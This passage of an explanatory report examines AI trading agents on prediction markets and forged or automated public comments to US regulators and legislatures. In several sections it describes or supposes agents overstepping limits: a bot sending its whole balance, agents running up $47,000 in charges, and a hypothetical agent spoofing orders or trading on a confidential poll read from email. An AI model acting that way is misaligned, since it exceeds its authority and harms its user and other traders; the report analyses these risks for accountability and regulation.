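With p = 0.5 and m = 0.4, f is one sixth, so an agent with $600 would spend $100 on 250 contracts. But if the candidate's real chance is 40%, the right stake is zero, and the agent has risked a sixth of Nora's money because its estimate was wrong. 0xjacobzhao therefore recommends a few preset stake sizes with a firm cap. He also doubts that agents forecast better than people. He thinks their advantage is speed and discipline, which matter most when prices change within seconds. In slower markets that call for judgement, such as elections, he thinks people keep an edge.

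### Fixed rules or an open goal

Public, an investing app, uses AI for the narrow job of turning a customer's request into fixed code. Grigera Naón reports that the approved rules can do anything from sending an alert when the odds change to buying and selling automatically. Kalshi supplies the contracts and handles the trades, and customers can also use its prices as a signal for trading other investments. The AI interprets Nora's words when it writes the plan, so a misunderstanding should appear on her screen before it costs her money, but she still has to notice it.

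Polystrat, an agent from the crypto project Olas, has much more freedom. Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026) describes how it works on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. The user downloads an app, deposits money, and either describes a strategy in plain language or accepts the default, which Olas calls "risky". The agent chooses markets and trades around the clock. It runs on the user's own computer, keeps a log of its activity, and holds the money in an account the user controls. According to 0xjacobzhao, it trades only in markets that settle within four days, and its code contains fixed limits.

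Fidelity means something different in each of these designs. If Nora uses Public, she can compare each trade with a rule she approved. But almost any trade Polystrat makes within its limits would match an instruction to make money on politics, including one she would have thought foolish. Olas also offers users rewards in its own token for running the agent, so someone could have a reason to keep it trading even if its bets lost money.

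### How firm the performance figures are

An article on the crypto exchange MEXC's site reports that Polystrat made more than 4,200 trades in roughly its first month, with a return of up to 376% on a single trade. Both figures come from Olas's own team. Olas's product page, *Polystrat*, later showed 11,431 trades. The trade counts are plausible, but they don't measure profit.

The 376% gain is less impressive than it looks, because any winning contract bought at 21 cents pays $1, a profit of 79 cents. If the market's prices are accurate, about one in five such bets will win, so an agent that makes thousands of trades is likely to have a few results like this by luck.

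Whalesbook's *AI Agents Dominate Prediction Markets, Outperform Humans* says that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, compared with 7% to 13% of human traders. The human figure is doubtful. Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* quotes the head of an AI company who puts the share of profitable Polymarket wallets at about 30%, which would leave the agents only slightly ahead. Even on Whalesbook's figure, around three in five agents had not made money.

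Win rates can mislead too. Another automated strategy, from UnifAI Network, buys contracts that are close to settling and cost more than 95 cents. 0xjacobzhao reports that it wins almost 95% of the time. At a price of 96 cents, a trader who wins 95% of the time loses an average of one cent per contract.

The most quoted figure is that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents, which MEXC attributes to the analytics platform LayerHub. Whalesbook reports it as a share of "wallet activity", which is a different quantity because a few busy wallets can produce most of the trades. The original figure is an estimate, since a wallet's address does not show whether a person or a program controls it. One person can also own many wallets, so the figure does not measure the share of people who use agents.

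### When the agent loses money

On 22 February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde made an expensive error outside any market. It tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on X and sent everything it held. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the amount sent at about a quarter of a million dollars, based on the bot's own account.

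That instruction stated a wish but did not limit what the bot could send. A cap on each transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped the payment however badly the bot misread the situation. The law often lets people recover money paid by mistake, but the owner first has to find the recipient. An exchange may be able to cancel a trade, although Quoine breached its contract by reversing its customers' trades.

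Customers of mainstream platforms have little more protection against their own agents. Finder reviewed the disclosures of five companies and found that all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all the risk of trades by agents they connect, and the company does not supervise those agents. Public makes customers solely responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them and for checking the instructions before they activate it. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a US brokerage fails, does not cover losses from an unwanted trade.

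The CFTC's rules offer Nora little help. The agency's March notice lists an exchange's duties to protect customers' funds and, where appropriate, to provide a way to resolve disputes. Neither duty requires Kalshi to refund her after her own software bought 1,000 contracts instead of the 100 she wanted.

Nora paid the full $400 for 1,000 contracts at 40 cents each, so she cannot lose more than that. In March, the CFTC asked whether exchanges should be able to offer trading on margin, in which the customer puts up only part of what she might owe. If exchanges offered it, an agent's mistake could cost Nora more than her account contained.

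How much she delegated also affects what she can prove. If Public's plan showed 1,000 contracts and she approved it, she will struggle to blame the software. If the plan showed 100 and the code bought 1,000, she has good evidence of a fault. With Polystrat she may never have mentioned a quantity, so it would be hard to show that the purchase was a mistake.

A spending limit works best when it runs outside the agent's own software. Mavrou describes two AI agents that spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up more than $47,000 in charges for the services they used. Rodrigo Coelho, who heads the company that investigated, warns that the bug behind a runaway agent may also break a budget counter in the same software. Coinbase's product for agents avoids some of this risk by using a separate account where the customer caps capital and trade size.

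### When the agent manipulates a price

US law forbids anyone to use a "manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with these contracts. It also bans spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of canceling them before anyone accepts them, usually to create a false impression of demand. Recklessness can be enough to violate the first prohibition under the CFTC's general anti-manipulation rule, Rule 180.1, but spoofing requires an intention to cancel.

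Prosecutors have proved this intention before, using a program's design and the instructions given to its programmer. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a commodities trader whose programs placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the orders to work like a decoy. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

Public's approval step would create similar evidence. If Nora approved a plan to post large orders and cancel them before they filled, an investigator would ask for that plan first. An open-ended goal leaves much less evidence. Suppose she tells an agent to make as much as it can on the governor's race, and it discovers that posting and cancelling large orders moves the price in a quiet market. Its log could show the orders and cancellations, but not that any person had wanted them.

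The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on derivatives, treats the acts of an agent "or other person" within the scope of their work as the principal's own. If Nora employs Sam, his intent may therefore count against her. The rule does not solve the problem if her software is a tool, because a tool has no intent to attribute to her.

Investigators would have to infer Nora's own state of mind from what she did before and after the trades. They would check whether she had asked how to move the price, and whether she had read the log, seen the cancelled orders and let the agent continue. Letting it continue after seeing them would support a charge of recklessness, and eventually one of intent. If the agent placed and cancelled such orders for the first time while she slept, the case against her would be weak. The objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose would help here.

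Exchanges can act on less evidence. The law requires them to have and enforce rules against abusive trading and to monitor their markets for manipulation. Because Kalshi's developer agreement makes the account holder responsible for all use of the account, Kalshi has a contractual claim against Nora even if a prosecutor would have no case. This protects other traders quickly, but it can also punish a user for conduct she could not realistically have foreseen.

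### When the agent trades on inside information

Derivatives law allows some trading on private knowledge. A farmer, for example, may trade wheat futures knowing how badly his own crop has done. Under Rule 180.1, such trading is usually a problem when the trader obtained the information by deception or used it in breach of a duty to someone else. A separate provision bars federal officials and employees from using non-public information from their jobs for personal gain. Anyone they tip off who knowingly trades on that information also breaks the law.

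Event contracts make the boundary harder to police, because one person or a small group may control the outcome. The news site Newsroom America reported that CFTC staff issued an advisory in September 2026 on "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say certain words or appear at an event. The speaker and her speechwriter may know the result in advance. The CFTC also recognises the counterargument that informed traders can make the price a better forecast.

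An agent with access to email can trade on inside information without its user's knowledge. Suppose Nora works for a company that polls for one of the candidates and has connected her work email to her agent. A confidential poll arrives overnight, and the agent reads it and buys 500 contracts before she wakes up. On the tool view, the purchase is hers, and she owed her employer a duty to keep the poll secret. But she had not seen the poll, so she did not knowingly use it.

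A regulator could argue that it was reckless to connect a pollster's work email to an agent told to profit from elections. In this area of law, recklessness means departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not realise what they were doing, and connecting the account might qualify. The argument would be much harder to make if a friend had sent the poll to the pollster's personal account by mistake.

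A rule that depends on knowledge can also reward people who avoid knowing. A dishonest user could connect the mailbox, give the agent a vague goal and later say that she never opened the message. Records of what the agent read before each trade would help expose this, especially if the same user profited from several confidential emails. It would also matter whether she reported the trade or kept the money once she found out.

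Public's design mostly prevents this, because the fixed code responds only to the conditions in the plan. Nora could still approve a plan because of something she has learned at work, but she would then have made the decision herself, and investigators could compare the time of her approval with the time she read the poll.

### Many agents, one trader

A prediction market can let Nora run fifty agents because her influence on prices depends on how much money she bets, not on how many accounts she has. But the exchange still needs to know that all fifty belong to her, for two reasons.

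Exchanges limit how many contracts a speculator may hold, or require large traders to explain their positions, where this is needed to reduce the threat of manipulation. Suppose the limit is 25,000 contracts and five of Nora's agents hold 8,000 each. Every agent is below the limit, but Nora holds 40,000. If xᵢ is the number of contracts in account i, π(i) is its owner and L is the limit, the exchange has to check this sum for each person P:

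Σ xᵢ ≤ L, over all accounts i with π(i) = P

It may also need to combine similar contracts. An agent could buy one contract on a candidate and another on his party, which are almost the same bet. The CFTC asked in March how exchanges should add up such positions and left the question open.

The second reason is wash trading. Suppose a contract last traded at 40 cents and few other orders are on offer. One of Nora's agents sells 500 contracts to another of her agents at 60 cents. Apart from fees, she has the same money and contracts as before, but the public record shows a jump to 60 cents. If another investor has approved a plan to buy when the odds pass 55%, his code will place an order even though nobody's opinion of the odds has changed.

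Two agents with the same owner but different strategies could also trade with each other by accident. This is not normally a wash sale, which requires an intent to avoid taking a genuine position in the market. But it creates the same false signal, so exchanges have good reason to block such trades automatically. They can do that only if they know the accounts share an owner.

A CFTC rule of 23 November 2026 should make these links easier to see. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, explains that exchanges will have to send the regulator a daily file on their customers. It will list each trader's name, contact details, occupation and employer, along with anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it. If Nora financed five friends' accounts and ran an agent in each, the files could link her to all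 five, even though the accounts were in her friends' names. Exchanges have 12 months from the rule's publication to comply.

Adding up accounts by owner does not address every kind of coordination. Ten thousand strangers might use agents that are built on the same model and all buy at the same moment. None of the agents is a Sybil, because each has a separate owner, but together they could move a price as one very large trader would. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that CFTC chair Michael Selig raised the possibility of such correlated trading at a forum on 28 October. The argument for treating the agents' positions as under common control would be stronger if a provider could direct them all.

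### An identity check or an open wallet

Polymarket operates a regulated US exchange and an offshore platform where people trade from crypto wallets. The company blocks the offshore platform in the United States, but Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026) reports that some Americans reach it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Selig has promised to find them and bring cases.

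Because blockchain transactions are public, journalists and rival traders can examine a suspicious wallet without waiting for a regulator. On Kalshi, outsiders can see prices and quantities but not who traded. But Kalshi can connect an account to a person, and the CFTC can demand that information.

On the offshore platform, a limit of 25,000 contracts per wallet would restrict nobody, because Nora could create another wallet in seconds. Investigators can look for wallets that receive money from the same source or trade at the same times, but these patterns only suggest a common owner and don't prove there is one. Agents make common ownership easier to hide, since software can vary the timing and size of trades across hundreds of wallets. Ars Technica reports that the CFTC uses AI to analyse trading patterns and decide where to investigate or send a subpoena.

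Identity checks also create privacy risks. A daily file linking people's bets to their home addresses and employers would be valuable to a thief, and might discourage some people from trading on sensitive subjects. A system that proved each trader was unique without naming them could support position limits while revealing less about traders. It would help much less against insider trading, because investigators need to know the trader's identity and employer.

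### What the CFTC did in 2026

Prediction markets had outgrown the temporary arrangements that governed them. Gayed, citing the trade publication DeFi Rate, puts US trading at $120.73 billion in October 2026, including $98.15 billion on Kalshi. The November rule replaced nine years of staff letters that had excused exchanges from reporting requirements designed for much larger derivatives. Besides requiring the identity files, the rule makes exchanges publish the time, price and size of trades almost immediately.

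Other measures concern which bets an exchange may offer and how it may advertise them. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a June proposal on the types of contract that exchanges can list. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) reports that a final rule followed on 4 December, with a two-step test of whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. On 3 December, the CFTC had also proposed restrictions on advertising to ordinary investors.

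Since 2021 the CFTC has required exchanges to have rules that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, whether or not AI is involved. An earlier proposal, Regulation AT, would have required some firms that trade by algorithm to register with the agency, but the CFTC withdrew it in 2020. None of the forty questions in the March 2026 notice is about traders who use AI.

At the October forum, Selig asked who is accountable for an agent's actions, whether its developer should register, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. His example was a household appliance that earned cryptocurrency and spent it on groceries. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), the agenda listed questions for discussion but no regulatory decision.

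Registration is the most immediate issue for providers. In September, CFTC staff extended a "no-action" position to providers of passive software, meaning staff will not recommend enforcement against those who meet its conditions. A program that only passes on Nora's order easily counts as passive. Public's service is a harder case, because an AI writes the rules but the customer approves them. Polystrat chooses the trades itself, so Olas would find it harder to call it passive.

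## Comments sent in residents' names to Southern California's air regulator

Unlike Kalshi, which checks who its traders are, a public agency that accepts comments by email often knows only the name at the bottom of each message, which anyone can type. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, received over 20,000 emails against a proposal through one advocacy company. Three people named as senders later told the agency they knew nothing about the emails.

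### The proposed fees and the campaign against them

The agency had spent nearly two years on two rules to cut smog-causing nitrogen oxides from gas furnaces and water heaters. The fees would have started at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026. The rules would also have set manufacturers targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. People could still have bought gas heaters, though probably at a higher price. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

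The opponents included the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), estate agents' associations and chambers of commerce. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for contacting officials. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If each sender wrote once, that is about one message for every 25 people approached. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed its results and reached its targets early in both rounds of outreach.

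About 250 people joined the board's meeting on 6 June 2025, in person or online. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. The vote sent the agency back to consider alternatives, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink, advertising his own work in a sponsored article, said the platform had made "the ultimate difference". Board members had other reasons to vote no. Klink counts almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The local US attorney had also threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The rules would have passed if two members had changed their votes, but the published reports don't identify any member whose vote the emails changed.

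### What three denials can establish

Planning Magazine reports that staff became suspicious after examining the emails' language and metadata. One message thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. An advocacy platform could send genuine messages for many users from one account, so the shared address does not prove forgery.

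The agency's cybersecurity team then wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and asked whether they had sent the comment or authorised someone else to send it. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, adds that a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four people on the list, and all four denied writing comments.

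Three denials among the five replies the agency received are not enough to conclude that 60% of all the emails, or 12,000, were forged. Even if the five people were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of denials would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because they chose to reply. Someone angry about a forged letter may be more likely to answer than someone who remembers clicking "send". Some people who deny writing may also have forgotten that they clicked. Without assumptions about the 167 people who did not reply, the share of the 172 who would deny writing could be anywhere from 1.7% (3 of 172) to 98.8% (170 of 172).

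The agency called the result inconclusive, and in March 2026 Nastri said it was considering a more "aggressive" check. At the same reply rate, it would have to write to about 3,400 people to get 100 answers. An earlier survey had a higher reply rate. InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017) reports that the Wall Street Journal contacted 345 people named on comments about a Department of Labor rule for financial advisers. Fifty replied, and 20 of those said they had not posted the comment, which is enough to show a serious problem even though the other 295 people did not answer.

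CiviClick's records would be better evidence than any survey. If the company logged when each resident approved a message and what text they saw, an investigator could compare the log with the emails the agency received. CiviClick has not published such a log.

### Whether AI wrote the emails

The Los Angeles Times reported that the platform generated the comments, but also that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since told the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick used no AI tools in this campaign, although it offers them to clients. The company also denies sending any email without consent. Klink says the agency did a poor job of telling people what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick informed residents and made it easy for them to contact the board. That account is consistent with the responses of the two people who confirmed their messages, but not with those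 of the three who denied theirs. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club doubts CiviClick's claim that it used no AI, and the agency has reached no firm conclusion.

CiviClick says that when a client uses its AI, the platform asks a resident questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and writes an email from the answers. Software that works this way only drafts messages, and no public evidence shows that an AI agent decided for itself what to file in the South Coast campaign.

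Consent matters more than who or what wrote the words. If a resident reads an AI draft, understands that it will go to the air district under her name, and sends it, the comment is hers, even if it is angrier than what she would have written, because she could have changed it. A comment sent in her name without asking her is a forgery, even if a person typed every word and she agrees with it.

Some kinds of consent fall between these two cases. Suppose a resident once signed a petition about energy bills and ticked a box that let the organiser contact her. The organiser may ask her to write to the air district, but may not write in her place. If the box had also let the organiser send officials messages about energy costs on her behalf, the organiser would have some authority to write for her, but probably not enough to say "I can't afford a new heater", which an official would take as her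 own account of her finances.

### Who was acting for whom

Klink has not said who paid for the campaign. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas, but he also runs his own firm. The published reports do not show that Sempra or SoCalGas paid.

| Link | Principal | Consent that would suffice | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
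| Client and Klink | The client | An agreement to campaign against the rules | Klink has not named the client |
| Klink and CiviClick | Klink, or the client through him | An agreement to contact residents and deliver their messages | Klink says CiviClick guaranteed results |
| CiviClick and a resident | The resident, for the message in her name | Her approval of the message and of where it will go | Two people confirmed and three denied |

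Money passes down this chain from the client, but only the resident can authorise a message in her name. Neither Klink nor his client could give CiviClick that permission, however clear their contract was. Nor could CiviClick obtain it by telling the agency that she had agreed, just as Sam cannot make himself Nora's agent by saying so.

CiviClick therefore acted for two parties whose interests could differ. Its paying customer wanted many messages, while a resident might have wanted to send a milder one or none. A guaranteed number of messages gives a company a reason to interpret consent loosely, though this does not show that CiviClick did so.

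The agency's inquiry also gave residents a chance to ratify comments they had not authorised. The 167 people who did not reply did not thereby ratify theirs, because many may never have seen the inquiry or the comment. Ratification after the vote would also have come too late for the board to consider it.

### The Bay Area letters

A similar dispute arose further north, where the Bay Area Air District has been debating when to enforce rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* summarises a San Francisco Chronicle investigation. ("Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support.) The Common Sense Coalition, which the business-backed Bay Area Council organised, had used a platform named Speak4 to email the district's board. The Chronicle confirmed that at least 10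 emails were sent in people's names without their consent. Anthony Clewis of San Pablo told the newspaper that his letter "was forged".

In this case the client has been identified, and more people have denied writing letters than in the South Coast case. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company paid by the Council sent at least 85 of the letters. Those letters were not necessarily forged, since a platform can also deliver letters that residents have approved.

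Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer her questions about its purpose. Takemura dates the Speak4 emails to 2025, so the donation came after at least some of them and alone does not show that Chevron paid for them. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by one year.

### Comments in dead people's names

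In 2026 the US Department of Labor invited comments on a proposal to make it easier for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts many American employers offer, to invest in assets such as private equity and cryptocurrency. Gibson Dunn's *DOL 401k Rule Comment Analysis* (2026) counts more than 47,000 responses, many of them based on organisations' templates. Such form letters are lawful if the people named on them agreed to sign.

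In August, Bloomberg reported that about 12,000 of the supportive comments showed signs of fabrication. According to the Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, these comments followed five templates, down to the punctuation and line breaks. They arrived in almost equal daily numbers from 29 April to 5 May and then stopped. None gave a city, state or email address, while nearly all of the 30,000 opposing comments did.

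One comment, filed in May, carried the name of Danna Oderman, who had died the previous December. Her son told Bloomberg she would never have used the comment's language. Another carried the name of a former diplomat who died in 2024. Karl Giberson, a retired professor, found his name on a comment that did not reflect his views "at all".

A dead person cannot have clicked "send" and forgotten about it, so these cases avoid one weakness of the South Coast survey. Bloomberg searched public records nationwide and found no other Danna Oderman, so the comment probably did not come from someone who shared her name. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) notes that Bloomberg tried to reach dozens of the people named and confirmed only five cases in which they or their families denied sending the comment. Five cases do not prove that all 12,000 were forged. The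 even daily totals suggest that someone uploaded the comments in batches, which the organiser of a genuine petition might also do. But such an organiser would normally have little reason to hide, and none of the more than two dozen firms and groups Bloomberg asked said they knew who was responsible.

The reports contain no evidence that AI wrote these comments. The repeated text in the comments helped expose them. A language model could have rewritten the five templates 12,000 different ways at little cost, leaving investigators to rely on the names, the missing details and the timing.

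### How New York punished fake comments to the FCC

The main precedent for punishing this conduct comes from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic. The FCC received 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general, Letitia James, later found that about 18 million were fake.

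According to the report James published in May 2021, Broadband for America, an industry group funded by large internet providers, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. The campaign relied on lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details by offering things like gift cards and prize draw entries. These companies were supposed to ask people to join the campaign, but nearly all the companies made up the responses instead. A college student also used software to file 7.7 million comments in support of the rules under invented names.

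James settled with three lead generators in 2021. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $250,000. In 2023 three more companies, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay a combined $615,000. The total, about $5.1 million, was slightly more than the industry group had spent on the comments.

The internet providers that funded the campaign paid none of these penalties. James criticised its organisers for ignoring warning signs but found no evidence that the providers had direct knowledge of the fraud. Clients who pay for a large number of comments therefore have a reason not to ask how a contractor obtained them. A duty to keep proof of each person's consent, and to check a sample before filing, would make ignorance a weaker excuse. The penalties also came too late to affect the decision, since the FCC had voted for repeal in December 2017.

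James could use legal powers to obtain companies' internal records, while the South Coast air district's staff could only write to residents and hope for replies.

### Requests for an investigation in California

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to use similar powers. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026), the groups wanted to know who had funded the South Coast campaign, whose names it had used without consent, and whether anyone had broken the law. Twenty-two state and local officials later made the same request about both California campaigns, and wrote to the district attorneys of San Francisco, Alameda and Santa Clara counties as well. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by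 mid-March. No charges or official findings were publicly known by early December 2026.

The state's bot-disclosure law does not cover comments to regulators. Section 528.5 of the Penal Code is a stronger possibility. According to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the section makes it an offence to knowingly and credibly impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Prosecutors would have to prove one of those purposes. They could argue that a forger meant to defraud the agency, but the forger might reply that he only wanted to influence a policy. They would also need to find out which of the people involved knew that a resident had not agreed.

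A new California statute, SB 1159, does not require a purpose of that kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) forbids knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" submitted information to a government agency or otherwise engaged with it. The section containing this ban sets no penalty of its own.

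The ban applies only when AI is used, so it would not cover a forger who pasted the same paragraph under thousands of names. If Clevinger's denial is correct, the ban would not have covered the South Coast emails either, even if all of them were forged.

SB 1159's new definitions exclude AI systems from the people entitled to take part in public processes. The bill also says that these definitions do not stop a person from using AI for her own engagement, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Nora's one edited comment on short-term rentals would easily qualify, but the forty that her agent filed in a day probably would not.

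Agencies may use a tool to check whether a submission contains AI-generated content, but it could flag a resident who had carefully approved an AI draft and miss a forged letter written by a person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) records a related objection from two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition. They feared that officials would have to question people about how they wrote their comments, which could discourage some from taking part. California's open-meetings law for local bodies lets people comment without giving a name or address, or under an alias. Cities and counties supported the bill because they feared that automated submissions would crowd out residents.

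The South Coast agency has considered a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. If the portal required each person to confirm a comment from her own email account, a platform could no longer file one in her name without her knowledge. This would make commenting harder for people who do not want to identify themselves, and someone could still invent names and confirm them through email accounts he controlled.

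## Counting names: Washington State's hearings and regulations.gov

The board of Southern California's air regulator could weigh the arguments in the emails it received without trusting the names on them. In Washington State, people can register for or against a bill without giving a reason, so if legislators cannot trust the names on that list, they have nothing else on it to consider.

### How people sign in on a bill

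According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Committee Sign In* page, a visitor can pick a hearing and a bill, ask to have her position noted for the record, and fill in a form until an hour before the hearing starts. The committee's members and staff can see her position, which becomes part of the legislative record. The form asks for her name, address and contact details, but The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that there appears to be no check on their accuracy. The technology news site GeekWire notes that the page has a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

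In February 2026 the legislature held hearings on Senate Bill 6346, a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million a year. The talk-radio station KVI (2026) counts 61,359 sign-ins against the bill in the Senate and 115,028 in the House. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) puts support at about 19,000 in the Senate and, on the eve of the House hearing, at under 10,000. The Senate's previous record was just over 45,000 sign-ins, on a property tax bill. KVI adds the two opposition totals and reports more than 170,000 people, but people could legitimately sign in for both hearings, and the sum counts them twice.

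Republican leaders had urged people to sign in and then cited the totals as proof that the public opposed the tax. John Braun, the Senate Republican leader, spoke of "overwhelming opposition".

### Duplicates and impersonations

April Berg, chair of the House Finance Committee, opened the hearing on 24 February by saying that someone seemed to have manipulated the system. According to The Center Square, she said an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicate records and over 200 people who had been signed in without their knowledge. She told FOX 13 Seattle that her staff had found the duplicates with a quick text search (*WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*).

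The day before, Invest in Washington Now, an advocacy group that supports the tax, had published higher figures. Its *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* reports 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing and 15,573 for the Senate one, with some names appearing 50 or even 100 times. The group had also confirmed more than 100 impersonations. Victoria Hunt, a state senator who co-sponsored the tax, found her name on the list of opponents twice. Someone had added Adam Glickman, an official of a union that backs the tax, to the list at 4:32 a.m., while he was asleep.

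Duplicates are easier to deal with than impersonations. Officials can count each name once, though this will wrongly merge some people who share a name. But if a forger enters Hunt's name once, the entry looks the same as one from a real opponent. The 200 known victims are only those who noticed, and senators and union leaders are more likely than most people to hear that their names are on a public list.

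The clerk could estimate the share of names that are forged by contacting a random sample of the people listed, since the form collects their contact details. If 400 people answered, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The main opposition group, Let's Go Washington, says it verified 101,062 of the 115,028 House opponents, or 88%. KVI reports the figure but does not explain how the group verified them.

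### A rival analysis of the same list

*The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, examines 123,289 records from the House list, downloaded the evening before the hearing, and finds oddities on both sides. Counting each name once and dropping names that appeared only at night left 90,408 opponents and 9,112 supporters, or about ten to one. A follow-up post, *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, removes every repeated name from both sides and finds about the same ratio.

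This is good evidence that duplicates did not create the margin. It is much weaker evidence against forgery, because a list of invented or stolen names, each entered once during the day, would pass both tests. The author acknowledges that the public data cannot verify anyone's identity.

The blog also argues that the supporters' entries look more suspicious. Between 1 and 6 a.m. on 20 February, 934 entries in favour of the tax arrived at a steady rate of nearly 190 an hour, and no name appeared twice. By the blog's calculation, a genuine batch would have contained about 60 repeats.

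That calculation is weaker than it looks because it treats the night's entries as repeated draws from a pool about the size of the bill's known daytime supporters. Most of the expected repeats would therefore be one person signing in twice. Different people rarely share a full name. By the blog's estimate, about 800 of Washington's 7.8 million residents are called John Smith, so a random group of 934 residents would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including one. If 934 different people had each signed in once, a list with no repeats would not be surprising. The steady overnight rate is harder to explain, and may mean that someone was working through a prepared list. The data do not show whether the people on such a list had agreed to be signed in.

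### What the sign-ins say about AI and public opinion

*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign against the tax as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The public evidence supports only the weaker claim that someone may have used automated tools. Invest in Washington Now pointed to repeated names entered within seconds of each other. But when hundreds of people sign in every hour, some who share a name will do so close together by chance, and others will submit the form twice because it does not confirm that the first attempt worked. The published list has no IP addresses, which might have helped separate these cases.

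Even if a program entered the names, it did not need AI. A language model is useful for writing thousands of different letters, but a sign-in can consist of a name, some contact details and the word "con". A short script or a few paid typists could produce the same list. Republicans rejected the idea of bots altogether, and the Washington Senate Republican Caucus, in *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* (2026), called the suggestion insulting to the people who had signed in.

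The House's chief clerk, Bernard Dean, said in February that his office was investigating and would improve the system. Berg said in a Washington House Democrats statement, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), that the state attorney general's office knew of the problem. That office would not say whether it was investigating. No official findings were public by early December 2026, so nobody has established who entered the false names or how.

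Voters later gave a different answer on the tax. After it became law, opponents put a repeal measure, Initiative 645, on the November ballot. OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026) describes the result as the state's first vote in favour of an income tax since 1932. *Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’ is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the initiative's backers had conceded defeat by 6 November.

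The sign-ins may still have been genuine. Opinions may have changed in eight months, and 100,000 opponents would be only about 1.3% of the state's residents. KUOW explains that sign-ins are a better measure of how well interest groups organise their members than of what the public thinks. A legislator would have learned more about the public's view from a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents than from a list of 100,000 volunteers, even if every sign-in was genuine.

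### How one filer could become 999,999 people

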